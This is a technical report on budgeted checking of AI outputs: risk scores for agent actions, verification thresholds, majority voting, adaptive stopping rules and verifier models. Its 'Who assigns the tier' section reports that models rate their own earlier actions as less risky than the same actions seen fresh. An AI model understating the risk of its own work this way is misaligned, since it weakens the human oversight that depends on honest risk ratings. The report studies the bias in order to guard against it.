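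Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to score the risk of 998,481 actions by AI agents from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 and sending meeting reminders 1.7. Anthropic considers the scores better for comparing actions than as absolute values, so the first is not necessarily 2.6 times as harmful as the second. An organisation has to put a dollar value on example actions at each level before multiplying a score by an error probability.

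### Who assigns the tier

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason not to let a model choose the tier of its own output, even though this is convenient because the model already has all the context. In tests of ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, models often rated an action as less risky when it appeared as their own earlier work than when they judged the same action in a new conversation. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just produced, so a test with prepared examples can make self-assessment look safer than it is. More reasoning did not reliably remove the bias.

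A fixed rule or a model in a new conversation should assign the tier instead, before the action. The producing model may still raise its own tier but not lower it.

### When the same score means different things

A signal that works well overall may be informative for short answers and nearly useless for long ones. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, studied how this affects checking on a limited budget. Three models wrote solutions to 500 programming problems, and two of them also answered 5,000 mathematics problems. Each output got an uncertainty score based on its token probabilities. The budget was a fixed share of what checking every output would require.

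Under a global threshold, the system divides each output's score by the expected effort of checking it, which Yang estimated from the length of the prompt. With a 10% budget, it checks an output if the result is in the top 10% of those seen so far. This favours outputs that take little effort to check. On Qwen3-8B's code, with a 20% budget, the global threshold checked 31% of the quarter of outputs that took the least effort to check, where 42% were wrong, but only 15% of the quarter that took the most, where 71% were wrong.

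Setting a separate threshold for each cost group avoids this competition. Yang sorted the outputs into four groups by expected cost and checked the top 10% of each group, or whatever share the budget allowed. The table gives the hit rate (the share of checks that found an error) at a 10% budget.

| Outputs | Random checks | Global threshold | Threshold per cost group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, code | 0.630 | 0.712 | 0.882 |
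| Qwen3-8B, code | 0.551 | 0.636 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 0.513 | 0.511 | 0.592 |
| LLaMA3-8B, mathematics | 0.605 | 0.848 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.242 | 0.524 | 0.322 |

Grouping helped with code but generally hurt with mathematics, where a single ranking already worked well, though at a 50% budget it helped slightly in both mathematics tests. The choice of groups also mattered, since random groups did slightly worse than no groups on Qwen3-8B's code. A more elaborate method, which kept adjusting one global rule as results came in, did not reliably improve on the simple global threshold. At a 10% budget, this method scored 0.689 on LLaMA3-8B's code and 0.356 on Qwen3-8B's mathematics.

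Yang also proves a limit on how much grouping can matter. The difference between the numbers of errors the two policies find is at most a constant times

Σ *w*ₖ |*δ*ₖ − *δ̄*|

where *w*ₖ is the share of outputs in group *k*, *δ*ₖ is how far apart the scores of right and wrong outputs lie in that group, and *δ̄* is the average of these distances. If the score separates right from wrong equally well everywhere, the sum is zero and grouping changes nothing. The formula doesn't show which policy is better when the groups differ. It also assumes that all groups have the same error rate, which was clearly untrue of Qwen3-8B's code.

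To choose between the policies, Yang proposes a warm-up test on labelled outputs. The system uses separate thresholds only if three conditions hold: they did at least as well as the global threshold in the warm-up, the correlation between score and error varies enough between groups (a variance of at least 0.002), and the groups' error rates differ by at least 3 percentage points. Otherwise it keeps the global threshold. In a separate analysis at a 10% budget, this test had a hit rate of 0.826 on LLaMA3-8B's code, against 0.689 for the global threshold and 0.847 for separate ones. On Qwen3-8B's mathematics, it kept the global threshold, which had a hit rate of 0.525, against 0.330 for separate ones. But the warm-up used half the data, which for the code meant labelling 250 outputs to decide how to check roughly one in ten. That is worthwhile only if the system will go on to produce many more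 outputs.

The hit rate can make a policy that checks very little look better than it is. A policy that makes one check and finds one error scores 1.0, while one that makes 100 checks and finds 75 errors scores 0.75. Yang acknowledges this and, for Qwen3-8B's code at a 20% budget, also reports how often each policy checked each group. Those figures imply 106 checks and 64 errors found for the global threshold, and 101 checks and 65 errors found for separate thresholds. The hit rate rose from 0.604 to 0.644, but separate thresholds found only one more error. Yang gives no such breakdown for the much larger gain on LLaMA3-8B's code, so it is unclear how many more errors they found there. A fairer comparison would let both policies spend the same amount on checks and count the errors found or, better still, the loss prevented. Yang tested only three models, all of them old.

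### Testing the signals before setting tiers

An organisation should start with a pilot sample drawn at random from each group of outputs it can identify in advance, such as a task type or a range of checking costs. The sample must include high-confidence outputs, or it will miss the errors among them. Reviewers who can't see the confidence scores mark each output right or wrong and estimate the harm of each error.

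The organisation should next test calibration within each group. If 95% of meeting notes with a confidence of about 0.9 are right, but only 75% of policy answers with the same confidence are, it should use error probabilities of 5% and 25% instead of the roughly 10% implied by the model's confidence.

The score's ranking also has to be tested within each group. If the fifth of policy answers that the score rates most suspicious contains half of the group's errors, it makes sense to split the group into tiers by score. If it contains only about a fifth, the score is no better than chance there, and every policy answer should get the group's average error rate.

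Finding no errors in a sample of 100 outputs is still compatible with an error rate of about 3%. At $5,000 of harm per error, as in the earlier example, that would mean a risk of $150 per output. For outputs that are rare but could do severe harm, the tier should therefore depend mainly on the harm until the sample is much larger.

The organisation should set the tiers only after this, using half of the pilot sample to choose the boundaries and the other half to test them. The boundaries follow from the price of the checks. A $10 human review that removes 90% of the loss pays for itself once an output's risk exceeds about $11. At a shadow price of $1.20, the boundary rises to about $13.

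## Sampling the same question again

Some outputs are too risky to release unchecked but not risky enough to justify a $10 human review. Self-consistency, which samples several answers to the same question and takes the most common one, is the easiest check to add for these because it needs no second model, documents or reviewer. The gain in accuracy depends on which answer the model tends to give.

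### When a vote helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample independently has a 60% chance of being right. A vote of five is right if at least three of the samples are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

If each sample has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote of five independent samples raises accuracy to 68%. If each sample has only a 40% chance, the vote lowers accuracy to 32%. With many more samples, the vote would almost always be right on the first kind of question and wrong on the second. An organisation with equal numbers of both kinds would pay five times as much as it would for single samples, and its overall accuracy would still be 50%.

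When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a large enough vote will settle on the right one. If the other 60% all goes to one wrong answer, the vote will settle on that instead. Single-sample accuracy is 40% in both cases, so predicting whether voting will help also requires knowing how often the wrong answers coincide.

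*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives a real example with two possible answers. GPT-OSS-120B judged whether coding agents' work met individual criteria. On about a fifth of the criteria, it was wrong more often than right. Its accuracy on these fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and 2.4% with seven. Using the same nine runs both to select these criteria and to supply the votes exaggerates the decline.

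### What more samples buy from newer models

In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy was 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Another model call, rather than a strict vote, picked the most consistent answer. Loo reports using 250 questions for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If Pro answered the same number, its errors fell from five to two and then to one.

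Per 1,000 questions, going from one sample to three takes 2,000 extra samples and prevents 12 errors, or about 167 samples per error. Going from three to fifteen takes another 12,000 samples and prevents 4 more errors, or 3,000 samples per error. A 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs 2.8 cents on Fable 5.2, so at these rates each error prevented would cost $4.67 in the first increase and $84 in the second. Models that reason at length write far more than 500 tokens, which raises both figures.

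Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at around ten samples and fell slightly beyond fifteen. Loo suggests that extra samples add noise to problems the model already solves. This is doubtful, because one question in 250 is worth 0.4 percentage points, so such a small decline could come from only a few questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, also found that an eight-sample vote almost never gets a problem wrong when the model mostly gets it right. The probability of such an error was at most 0.2% for every model and benchmark tested.

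Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, compared one sample with a vote among five samples on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The last column below comes from a separate run with one sample per question.

| Model | First of the five samples | Vote of five | Separate single sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
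| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7% | 62.6% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.9% | 68.9% | 63.2% |

The vote corrected 18 of GPT-5's 28 errors and introduced none. However, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did almost as well in the separate run with one sample, so much of the apparent gain may come from an unusually weak first sample. The two small models gained more clearly, though for the 7B model the vote corrected 98 answers and spoiled 58.

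Newer models also repeat their mistakes. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a contract supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. They asked one question about each of 93 contracts, repeating it twelve times across four versions of the request. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same label all twelve times for 76 contracts, and 70 of those labels were right (92%). GPT-5.6 Terra was right on 64 of the 72 contracts it labelled consistently (89%), and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 66 of 77 (86%). In a smaller test with 30 contracts, GPT-6 Astra never changed its label on 28, and six of those labels were wrong. Human annotators supplied the correct labels, so a few of these errors may be debatable readings. Voting across the repeated answers produced only small and uncertain gains.

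### Stopping when the answers agree

An organisation can save samples by stopping as soon as the result of the vote is clear. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a rule for this called Adaptive-Consistency. After each sample, a program counts the votes for the leading answer, *v*₁, and for the runner-up, *v*₂. It then estimates the probability that the leader would stay ahead if sampling continued indefinitely. The rule initially treats every split between the two answers as equally likely, so once votes are counted, the leader's share of the split follows a Beta distribution with parameters *v*₁ + 1 and *v*₂ + 1. The probability that the leader stays ahead is the part of that distribution above one-half. Sampling stops when this probability exceeds 0.95 or the number of samples reaches a cap, usually 40.

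| Votes for leader and runner-up | Probability that the leader stays ahead | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0.938 | Sample again |
| 4–0 | 0.969 | Stop |
| 5–1 | 0.938 | Sample again |
| 6–1 | 0.965 | Stop |
| 7–2 | 0.945 | Sample again |
| 8–2 | 0.967 | Stop |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rule used an average of 10 samples instead of 40, and accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 76.2%. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model whose answers varied more, needed an average of 21.7. Both models are long obsolete. A current model will often give the same answer four times in a row, so the rule's four-sample minimum accounts for most of the samples it uses. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 would let it stop after two matching answers.

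The 0.95 is a probability about the outcome of a longer vote, so the rule does not protect against an error that the model repeats.

*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of samples needed to settle a vote grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the top two answers, so halving the gap quadruples the number of samples. If a model gives one answer 40% of the time and another 30%, the paper's formula implies that it takes roughly 420 samples to reduce the chance of misidentifying the most common answer to 5%. It would make more sense to use a different kind of check long before that point.

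Huang and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using more information from each one. At the end of a line of reasoning, the model might assign 26%, 43%, 21% and 10% to four options. Their method uses all four probabilities, while an ordinary vote counts only the option the model picks. On a multiple-choice benchmark, their method needed 46% to 96% fewer samples than rules that count answers, with the largest reductions on the closest votes. They tested only small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

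They also prove that the method saves nothing if the model always puts all its probability on one option by the time it answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, comes close to this, according to *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026). When one of its samples disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically still favoured the option it had picked over the next best by at least 780 million to one.

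Another way to get more from each sample is to vary the solution method. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between reasoning in prose and writing a program that computes the answer, and can stop when the two agree. It also applies Aggarwal and colleagues' rule, because some questions suit only one method. A program and a prose argument seem less likely to share a mistake than two prose arguments, but the comparison only works for questions that a program can answer.

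Stopping partway through a single line of reasoning is riskier. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) repeatedly asked models for their current answer as they reasoned, and tested 3,520 rules for stopping once these answers agreed. One rule saved 32% of the tokens, but one in nine of its stops kept an answer that the model would later have abandoned, usually for a correct one. Requiring agreement over a longer stretch reduced this to about 7% of stops, but also reduced the token savings to 8%. No rule met the standards for safety and savings that the researchers had set in advance, although a method based on the model's confidence did.

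### Moving samples between questions

Most votes among repeated samples don't change the result. In tests of very small models, *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) calculates that voting only on the questions where it helps would take 23–30% as much compute as sampling every question five times. This calculation assumes knowing beforehand which questions those are, but it shows how much compute a better allocation could save.

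Suppose an organisation can draw 12 samples for four questions, each with two possible answers. The table shows the chance that a majority vote is right. It leaves out even numbers of samples because a second or fourth sample doesn't raise that chance if ties are broken at random.

| Chance that one sample is right | 1 sample | 3 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 |
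| 70% | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 |
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 |
| 40% | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 |

Taking three samples of each question gives an expected 2.756 right answers. The organisation can instead take one sample of each and add the other eight in pairs, giving each pair to the question where it raises the expected number of right answers most. The first pair goes to the 70% question (+0.084), the second to the 90% question (+0.072), the third to the 70% question again (+0.053) and the last to the 60% question (+0.048). The 40% question keeps its single sample. This gives an expected 2.857 right answers, about 2.5 percentage points more per question for the same number of samples.

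In practice, nobody knows these percentages. The classifier that Zhai and colleagues trained had to predict them from features such as a question's length. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, Nguyen (2026) uses the first samples instead. The method, UAB, takes two samples per question, stops where they agree and divides the rest of the budget evenly among the other questions. With 16 samples for four questions, it spends eight on the first round. If the answers match on two questions, the other two get four more samples each, for a total of six each. The total never exceeds the budget, which a stopping rule can't guarantee. But UAB needs all the questions at once, so it suits overnight batches better than a live chat. It also stops too early when both samples give the same wrong answer. On a two-answer question, this happens 16% of the time if the model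 is right 60% of the time.

Nguyen tested UAB on five sets of math and logic questions, with an average of four samples per question. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | One sample | Four samples each | Adaptive-Consistency | UAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.4% | 45.0% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 41.8% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0% | 59.8% | 61.8% | 62.9% |
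| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.7% | 63.5% | 66.4% | 66.2% |
| Gemma3-27B | 70.5% | 71.6% | 73.5% | 73.1% |

UAB beat uniform sampling on all five models, by an average of 2.3 points. Adaptive-Consistency did slightly better than UAB on the two largest, but only after Nguyen tuned its threshold on each set of questions so that it used four samples on average. With 16 samples per question, UAB had no significant advantage over uniform sampling.

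*PETS* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) aims instead to return the same answers as a vote of 64 samples per question while using far fewer samples. The offline version works on a whole batch and repeatedly gives the next sample to the question where it seems most likely to help settle the vote. The online version handles questions as they arrive. It takes four samples, estimates the question's difficulty from their pattern of agreement, and then sets the number of further samples.

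PETS saved up to 75% of samples offline and 55% online. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b needed 2,580 samples offline to match the large vote on every question, against 10,393 with uniform sampling. But after 2,580 samples, uniform sampling already matched the large vote on 97% of questions, and its accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 82.5% for PETS. On another model, uniform sampling was slightly more accurate than PETS (76.5% against 76.3%). The 75% saving therefore comes mostly from matching the large vote on the last few questions, and an organisation that only wants accuracy gains much less. PETS also needs a reasonable budget. When Nguyen tested it with four samples per question, it did worse than uniform sampling on all five models, though it caught up with UAB by sixteen.

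Agreement with a larger vote is also the wrong target when that vote is wrong. In the worked example, PETS can't distinguish the 40% question from the 60% question, because the model gives one answer 60% of the time on both. If the last pair of samples goes to the 40% question, the expected number of right answers falls from 2.857 to 2.761, almost exactly what uniform sampling achieves. UAB can't distinguish the two questions either.

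### Errors that more votes make worse

Bahuguna measured how common such questions are, using 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single sample, voting reduced the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. If a model gets a question right a fifth of the time, voting can lower its accuracy there by at most 20 points, but it can add up to 50 points on a question the model gets right half the time. A smaller number of large gains can therefore outweigh many modest losses. Some of the losses came from removing lucky guesses, since guessing among four options is right 25% of the time.

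An organisation that must choose one policy for all these questions should therefore still vote, if the small gain is worth the extra samples. It could do much better if it knew when not to vote. Bahuguna estimates that choosing the best number of samples for each question would raise Qwen's accuracy by 10 to 12 points over a single sample, but found no low-compute signal that achieved this gain. One rule accepted the leading answer if at least three-quarters of the first eight samples agreed, and otherwise took a vote of 64. It cut Qwen's average to 40 samples per question, but accuracy was 36.8%, practically the same as always using 64. Even on questions where at least three-quarters of all samples agreed, the leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

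Token probabilities were no more useful. Averaging the model's uncertainty over the whole text mostly measured how predictable the prose was. The model's certainty about its final answer letter was slightly higher for right answers across the benchmark, but did not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Bahuguna concludes that better decisions probably require evidence from outside the model's samples, such as scores from a trained verifier, which would use compute that could otherwise go to more samples.

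Both models are small and old, and neither was trained to reason at length. Bahuguna tried to repeat the experiment with three reasoning models but could not do so on a small budget with paid online services. Althoubi studied the effect of reasoning directly with two sizes of Qwen3, which can run with its reasoning mode on or off. Switching modes leaves the model's weights unchanged, so differences in training can't explain the results. Each version answered each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times.

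Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives six wrong answers and four of them are identical, 6 of the 15 pairs match, for a score of 0.4. Switching reasoning on raised the average score in all ten comparisons. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 rose from 0.297 to 0.487. The problems left unsolved with reasoning on are harder, which might have explained the increase, but the score still rose in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that both modes got wrong at least twice.

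More matching errors should make voting less effective, but reasoning also produces fewer errors. The distribution of wrong answers affects voting mainly when fewer than half the samples are right, and reasoning reduced the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Across eight models, voting on MATH-500 recovered about a quarter of the accuracy missing after one sample, whether or not the models reasoned. Reasoning models gained fewer percentage points because they had less left to gain.

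Giving more weight to confident samples did not help. Althoubi tried seven such methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

Disagreement is a useful warning even when the vote can't correct the error. For 17 contracts in Zhang and colleagues' larger test, Sonnet 5 didn't give the same valid label all twelve times, and their figures imply that only about half of its individual responses on those contracts were right. If an error costs $50, one of these answers has a risk of about $25, enough to justify a $10 review. An answer that was the same all twelve times has a risk of about $4 and can go out without review. If an error costs $5,000, even the unanimous answer has a risk of almost $400, so a person should review it however many times the model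 repeats it.

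## Scoring outputs with a verifier model

If a model gives the same wrong answer twelve times, voting makes it look perfectly reliable. A verifier model checks the answer itself, so it can sometimes catch such an error for far less than a $10 human review. But verifiers also make errors, and the money spent on them could instead pay for more attempts at the question.

### One score or a written examination

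A one-pass verifier reads the question and the answer and returns a score. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, built one from a model with 1.5 billion parameters by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. They collected answers to mathematics problems from ten models and trained the verifier to score right answers above wrong answers to the same problem. This training teaches it only to rank answers to the same problem, so an organisation would have to calibrate the scores before using them to decide which answers to release.

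A reasoning verifier writes out an examination of the answer before giving its verdict. Any chat model can do this when asked, although special training helps. The drawback is the compute required, because the examination can be longer than the answer. Montgomery and colleagues compared their scorer with Heimdall, a reasoning verifier built from the same 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers. Scoring 32 answers to a competition problem took 2% as much compute as writing them, while having Heimdall examine each answer once took about 155% as much. On one graphics processor, writing the answers took 24 minutes, scoring them took 1.7 seconds, and two Heimdall examinations of each took 57 minutes.

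A scorer can choose among answers in several ways. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on three sets of math problems and on GPQA's science questions.

| Choice among 32 answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Most common answer | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest single score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
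| Highest total score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Highest average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Choosing the answer with the highest single score did worse than a plain vote on all three mathematics sets. Among 32 answers, the scorer is likely to badly overrate at least one wrong one. Adding up the scores for each distinct answer partly protects against this. If five samples give 12 and score 0.3 each, while three give 15 and score 0.9 each, a vote picks 12 but the totals, 1.5 and 2.7, favour 15. The gain over a vote is small, since 2.5 points on AIME 2025 is less than one of its 30 problems, but it appeared on all four sets and took almost no extra compute.

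At equal compute, the scorer was usually more accurate. With 13.8 minutes per AIME 2025 problem, combining its scores with a vote was 15.3 percentage points more accurate than using Heimdall. Most of that gap comes from the number of attempts. In 13.8 minutes the model can write 16 answers for the scorer, but only one or two if Heimdall has to examine them. At 15.7 minutes, enough for about four answers with Heimdall, the lead fell to 2.8 points. Heimdall was more accurate above 22.5 minutes per problem, when further attempts added little.

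### More attempts or more verification

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied the same trade-off for reasoning verifiers. They measured compute in units of one solution:

compute = *S*(1 + *λV*)

Here *S* is the number of solutions, *V* is the number of verifications of each, and *λ* is the length of a verification relative to a solution. A plain vote has *V* = 0. With *λ* = 2, four solutions with 32 verifications each use 4 × 65 = 260 units of compute, as much as a vote among 260 solutions. Earlier studies compared the two methods at the same number of solutions, which made verification look far more efficient than it was.

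In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B attempted 128 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and a version of the same model with extra training checked the solutions. The verifier needed 8 times as much compute as self-consistency to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat self-consistency's best result by 3.8%. Other models showed the same pattern, but the numbers were very different.

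| Solver and verifier | Problems | Compute to match the vote | Gain over the best vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with verifier training | MATH | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, with verifier training | MATH | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA | not given | 2.5% at 256× |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |

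The verifier helped most on hard problems, where it improved on the vote by up to 30% in relative terms. Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a growing compute budget. In their fit, the best number of solutions grows as compute to the power 0.57, and the best number of verifications per solution grows as compute to the power 0.39. With ten times the compute, the best split should therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verifications of each.

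All of these models are old, but a more important limit is that the formula counts verification tokens and solution tokens equally, because one model writes both. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that a verifier much smaller than the generator can save more compute than it uses. At current prices, using a smaller verifier makes a large difference. Suppose Fable 5.2 reads a 1,000-token question and writes a 500-token solution for 2.8 cents. If it also verifies the solution 32 times, writing 1,000 tokens each time, that costs another $1.66. With Haiku 5.5, the same 32 verifications cost 2.1 cents, less than one more solution from Fable 5.2.

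A cheap verifier saves money only if it can judge a stronger model's work. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among five attempts by the newer GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench V2 task. The success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, or about three more of the benchmark's 89 tasks. A flawless verifier would have reached 92.1%, so Flash achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

The gain was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, where Flash chose among three attempts, each by a different model. It reached 78.2%, 1.4 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three, achieves alone. That is a small gain for the computation needed to make three attempts and verify them.

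Each time Flash compared two attempts, it scored them 24 times, eight times on each of three criteria. To limit the number of pairs, Kwok and colleagues first compare each attempt with two others chosen at random, then compare every attempt with the few that did best. With 20 attempts and the best three, this takes 74 comparisons, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

### The ceiling on success

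A verifier that accepts some wrong answers limits how often the submitted answer is right, however many attempts a system makes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives this limit for a system that makes several attempts and submits a random one that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and wrong but accepted with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The verifier accepts 34% of attempts in all, and 0.27 / 0.34 = 79.4% of those are right. Making more attempts raises the chance that the verifier accepts something, but it doesn't change that 79.4%. The chance of submitting a right answer after *N* attempts is

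0.794 × (1 − 0.66ᴺ)

where 0.66 is the chance that the verifier rejects an attempt.

| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is right | Submitted answer is right | Average attempts made, stopping at the first acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 76% | 64% | 2.4 |
| 8 | 94% | 77% | 2.8 |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% | 2.9 |

With 16 attempts, at least one is almost certainly right, but the system still submits a wrong answer, or none, about a fifth of the time. The last column follows from the same reasoning. Every attempt the verifier accepts is equally likely to be right, so the system can submit the first one and stop. It then gets the same success rate as with 16 attempts while making only about three on average.

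In general, if *p* is the chance that an attempt is right, *τ* the share of right attempts the verifier accepts and *f* its false acceptance rate, the ceiling is

*pτ* / (*pτ* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the example, halving the false acceptance rate to 5% raises the ceiling from 79% to 89%, while accepting every correct attempt raises it only to 81%. On a harder question, where 10% of attempts are correct, the original verifier has a ceiling of 50%.

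Because the ceiling depends so much on difficulty, putting an average *p* into the formula overestimates it. If attempts succeed 55% of the time on half the questions and 5% on the other half, the average is still 30%, but the ceilings are 92% and 32%, which average 62% instead of 79%. Real questions vary at least this much. Llama-3-8B solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average, which would mean a 96% chance of at least one success in ten attempts if all problems were equally hard. The true figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

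Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the same limit to grade verifiers. They define verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right, which is 79 − 30 = 49 points in the example. An organisation can estimate it without running repeated attempts, by labelling one batch of outputs the verifier has judged as right or wrong. Across 144 pairings of solver and verifier, the estimate predicted the actual improvement well when the solver could make up to ten attempts, and less well with three.

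### What real verifiers miss

Real verifiers differ widely in which errors they make. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), one language model used as a verifier on MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A scoring model called AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers on other test sets but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in those test sets were deliberate corruptions, which may be easier to spot than natural mistakes, so the two models' rates aren't strictly comparable.

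The choice of verifier depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, Iyengar's formula gives a success rate of 25% for the lenient verifier and 18% for the strict one after one attempt. Both reach 45% after three attempts. Beyond that the strict verifier does better, because its maximum success rate is 93%, compared with 52% for the lenient one. An organisation that can make only one or two attempts should prefer the lenient verifier if an empty result is as bad as a wrong one. If a wrong answer does more harm than an empty result, the strict one may be better from the start.

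Verifiers can also accept text that isn't an answer. *Checking the Checkers* cites tests in which the "answer" was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. Simple rules can reject such outputs before they reach the verifier.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models of up to 72 billion parameters as verifiers on nine sets of problems. Models gained least from verifying their own answers and most from a verifier of a different family, such as a Qwen model checking a Llama model. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Reasoning models had almost nothing to gain from checking their own answers separately, perhaps because they already check as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for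 the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The gains from verification also varied by task, and were larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku takes much less work than solving one, but checking a factual answer requires knowing the fact.

A bigger verifier isn't always better. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. Verifiers recognised right answers more reliably on easy problems, and caught weak generators' errors more easily than strong generators' errors. In some cases with strong generators, or with very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o was no more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much. Money for a bigger verifier may be better spent on checking weaker generators. With GPT-4o as the verifier, Gemma2-9B nearly matched Gemma2-27B,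 and the gap between them shrank by 76%.

Longer reasoning can also make up for size. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested whether models could judge individual steps in difficult mathematical solutions, using a score that balances performance on right and wrong steps. With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20B improved from 59.7 to 70.9. The six-times-larger gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 with low effort and 74.6 with high effort. GPT-5 also improved, by a relative 12%. None of these studies covers the models that most organisations would choose as verifiers today, so their rankings are less useful than their method of measuring both error rates, which organisations can apply to their own outputs.

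### Asking the judge again

Verdicts from language models vary from call to call. Taking the majority verdict from several calls, like taking a vote among answers, favors the verdict that is most likely on a single call, even when that verdict is wrong. If each call has a 75% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of nine independent calls will accept it 95% of the time.

Iyengar gives the exact condition for when this does damage. Let *T*₁ and *F*₁ be the shares of right and wrong answers that one call accepts, and *T*ₖ and *F*ₖ the shares that a majority of *k* calls accepts. With many attempts to choose from, repeated calls lower the ceiling if

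*F*ₖ / *F*₁ > *T*ₖ / *T*₁

They do damage if they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, so a rise in false acceptances alone isn't enough.

The test used answers by Llama-3.1-70B and recorded verdicts from eight language models. Each call went to one of the eight at random.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, nine calls relative to one | ×1.03 | ×1.07 |
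| Wrong answers accepted, nine calls relative to one | ×1.05 | ×0.75 |
| Average ceiling with one call | 71.8% | 56.9% |
| Average ceiling with nine calls | 71.7% | 63.8% |
| Change in success, 4 to 64 attempts | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

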